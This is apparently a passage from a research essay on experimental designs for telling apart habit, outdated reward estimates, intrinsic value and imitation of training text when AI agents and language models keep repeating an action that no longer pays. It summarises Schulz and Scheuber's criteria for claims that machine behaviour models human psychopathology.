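An agent that has missed the change stops pressing only when there are both forced waits and a penalty for pressing. With the penalty alone, it would wait about twice in 2,000 trials, too rarely to learn that waiting is now rewarded. With forced waits alone, it would learn this but have no reason to stop pressing, so its rate of pressing would depend on how it chose between equally good options. With both, an agent that averages its rewards would come to prefer waiting after about 280 trials, as calculated earlier.

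A credit error produces the same pattern. It can't explain the pressing here, because the button did work in training, but an experimenter who got a trained agent from someone else may not know its history. To find out, the experimenter can put another copy of the agent back in its original training environment and force it to wait instead of pressing. If the rewards keep coming, the press never mattered and the agent had made a credit error, but if they mostly stop, the press did produce rewards in training.

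Habit and intrinsic value are harder to separate. With both the cost and the forced waits, a press is worth 0.9 − 0.2 + 0.3 = 1.0 to the agent that values pressing, and a wait is worth 0.9, so that agent keeps pressing. A habitual agent like the one in the minimum-description-length model, which by default presses 95 per cent of the time, does best by pressing 72 per cent of the time. Raising the cost to 0.4 doesn't separate them well, because the agent that values pressing should then stop and the habitual agent's best rate also falls, to 26 per cent.

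A more informative test gives the agent a new way to produce the same result. The experimenter could replace the button with two cords, one that turns on the light the button used to turn on and one that does nothing. Neither affects the reward. An agent that values the light should come to prefer the first cord, while one that pressed the button only out of habit has no reason to prefer either. The test should use copies that have already learned, from forced waits, that the light has no bearing on the reward. Otherwise they might pull the first cord to get the reward.

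To test whether the agent values pressing itself, the experimenter can move the button and see whether the agent finds a new path to it. Langosco and colleagues show how to score such a test. They compared how likely an agent's path through a small grid would be if it were pursuing some goal with how likely it would be if it were following a fixed rule. When the agent went to the true goal's old location after the goal had moved, they calculated a probability of 0.9999 that it was pursuing a goal. For a policy that had memorised one route and got stuck when it started somewhere else, the probability was 0.067. They acknowledge that the calculation quickly becomes impractical in large environments.

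Because chance can affect a whole run, each matched set of copies should count as one observation, however many trials it contains. Schulz treated each pair of copies this way. If all the differences go in the same direction, an exact test with eight pairs gives p = 2/2⁸ = 0.0078. With four pairs, the smallest possible p-value is 0.125.

Schulz's yoked copies mostly gave up the answer that had a cost, which counts against a strong habit in that model. But every yoked copy faced the cost, so the results can't show whether the copies would have kept giving the answer out of indifference if it had no cost.

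### Ruling out imitation

A language model might also persist because its training text contains descriptions of people who do. Anyone who claims that its behaviour resembles a human habit or compulsion has to address this possibility. In *When Can an AI Agent Serve as a Model of Human Psychopathology?*, Schulz and Scheuber (2026) propose three criteria for such claims.

The cause criterion requires a comparison with an identical copy that did not go through the experience. The researcher also has to show what changed in the machine's abilities or choices, beyond a questionnaire score, and whether the change survives a fresh conversation. A change that survives is in the weights, while one that disappears was caused by the text in the context.

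Under the alternatives criterion, researchers check whether anything other than a process shared with people could explain the result. When text in the context produced the change, Schulz and Scheuber propose asking at least two models from other developers to forecast it. Each is given the same text and predicts how a person would respond and how a model would. If the forecasts get the direction and size of the change right, the experiment can't distinguish a human-like process from a continuation of familiar text. The tested model might still have the human-like process, since that process would produce the same response.

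Three models from other developers predicted the results of a study in which GPT-4 scored higher on an anxiety questionnaire after reading about traumatic events and lower again after a relaxation text. They predicted both the rise and the fall, including their approximate size.

A forecast of this kind isn't possible when rewards have changed the weights, because there is no text to show the other models. Schulz and Scheuber instead propose a "told copy", which reads a description of the training but does not go through it. For the button, an untrained copy could read that it had pressed 2,000 times and that nine presses in ten had earned a reward. If it persisted as much as the trained agent, we could not distinguish the trained agent's persistence from the effect of a description. If it did not, the training must have had an effect that the description lacked. The researcher should first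 use another task to check that the copy can use such descriptions.

The correspondence criterion requires an intervention for which rival theories predict different results. In the learned-helplessness experiments, for example, theories that matched on the animals' behaviour predicted different results from silencing a particular brain region while a rat had control over its shocks. When Amat and colleagues did this, the rats still learned to end the shocks, but the next day they were as passive in a new task as rats that had never had control. This supported the theory that passivity is the default.

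Schulz and Scheuber applied the criteria to 43 published studies, including the slot-machine and trap experiments described earlier. Most compared the machine with an identical copy, and 11 fully met the cause criterion. No study of machines trained on text used a test to rule out extrapolation from that text. Nine studies did not need such a test to explain their results, because their agents had never learned from text or every condition used the same input. Three studies tested a human theory against its rivals, but none conclusively.

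Two language models coded the studies, and no human coders have checked their work. The models agreed on the overall class of 41 studies but agreed less often on the alternatives criterion. The main finding about extrapolation seems fairly safe, because it is easy to see whether a study measured a forecast or included a told copy.

The paper's worked case concerns outcome devaluation, not a broken link between action and outcome. It compares excess habit and weak goal-directed control as explanations of compulsive behaviour. If excess habit is responsible, persistence should appear only after long training, the agent should know which action earns which outcome, and silencing the pathway from cue to response should stop the persistence. If weak goal-directed control is responsible, the length of training should make little difference, the agent should have a poor knowledge of which action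 earns which outcome, and silencing the pathway should not stop the persistence.

The tests here adapt that approach to a broken link. They use the agent's estimates of the reward's probability after acting and after waiting, instead of its knowledge of which action earns which outcome. Free rewards can leave an agent indifferent between acting and waiting, so the tests add a penalty for acting. They also force the agent to wait at times, because it may otherwise not notice the change. The final devaluation test gives no feedback, so that the agent can't learn during it, but a degradation test has to give feedback unless the experimenter tells the agent that the link is broken.

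### Where the tests fall short

More than one explanation can apply to the same agent. Suppose an agent has both an outdated estimate and a habit like the one in the worked experiment. With the cost alone, it would press almost every time, but after enough forced waits its rate might fall to 72 per cent. The drop would come from correcting the estimate, and the remaining presses from the habit. An experimenter who recorded only whether the agent stopped would miss the drop. The order of the tests also matters, since an agent may seem indifferent only because it has not yet had a reason to use what it has learned.

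A language model told that its button no longer works may stop pressing it because it takes the statement as an instruction to stop. To check for this, the experimenter can give the same message to a copy of the model whose button still works. If that copy also stops and never tests the button, it is acting on the message rather than the evidence.

However, in Gumaan's small models, an instruction not to repeat a failed call made the call slightly more likely, perhaps because the instruction had to name it. This kind of copying doesn't fit neatly into any of the five explanations. An experimenter can distinguish it from a habit stored in the weights by replacing the exact call in the instruction with a description, which should reduce only the copying.

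Silencing a habit pathway would give stronger evidence, as removing the default network did, but only if the experimenter can find such a pathway. In gpt-oss-20b, Arghal and colleagues could change the model's choice of action only by altering its activity in all layers at once. Okcu and colleagues also had limited success controlling its actions by editing its internal activity, although text from its reasoning on another decision could redirect them. Schulz and Scheuber acknowledge that current networks rarely have components that researchers can separate like this. Without separable components, a claim about habit in a language model has to rest on its behaviour, and other models might predict much of that behaviour from what people have written about habits.
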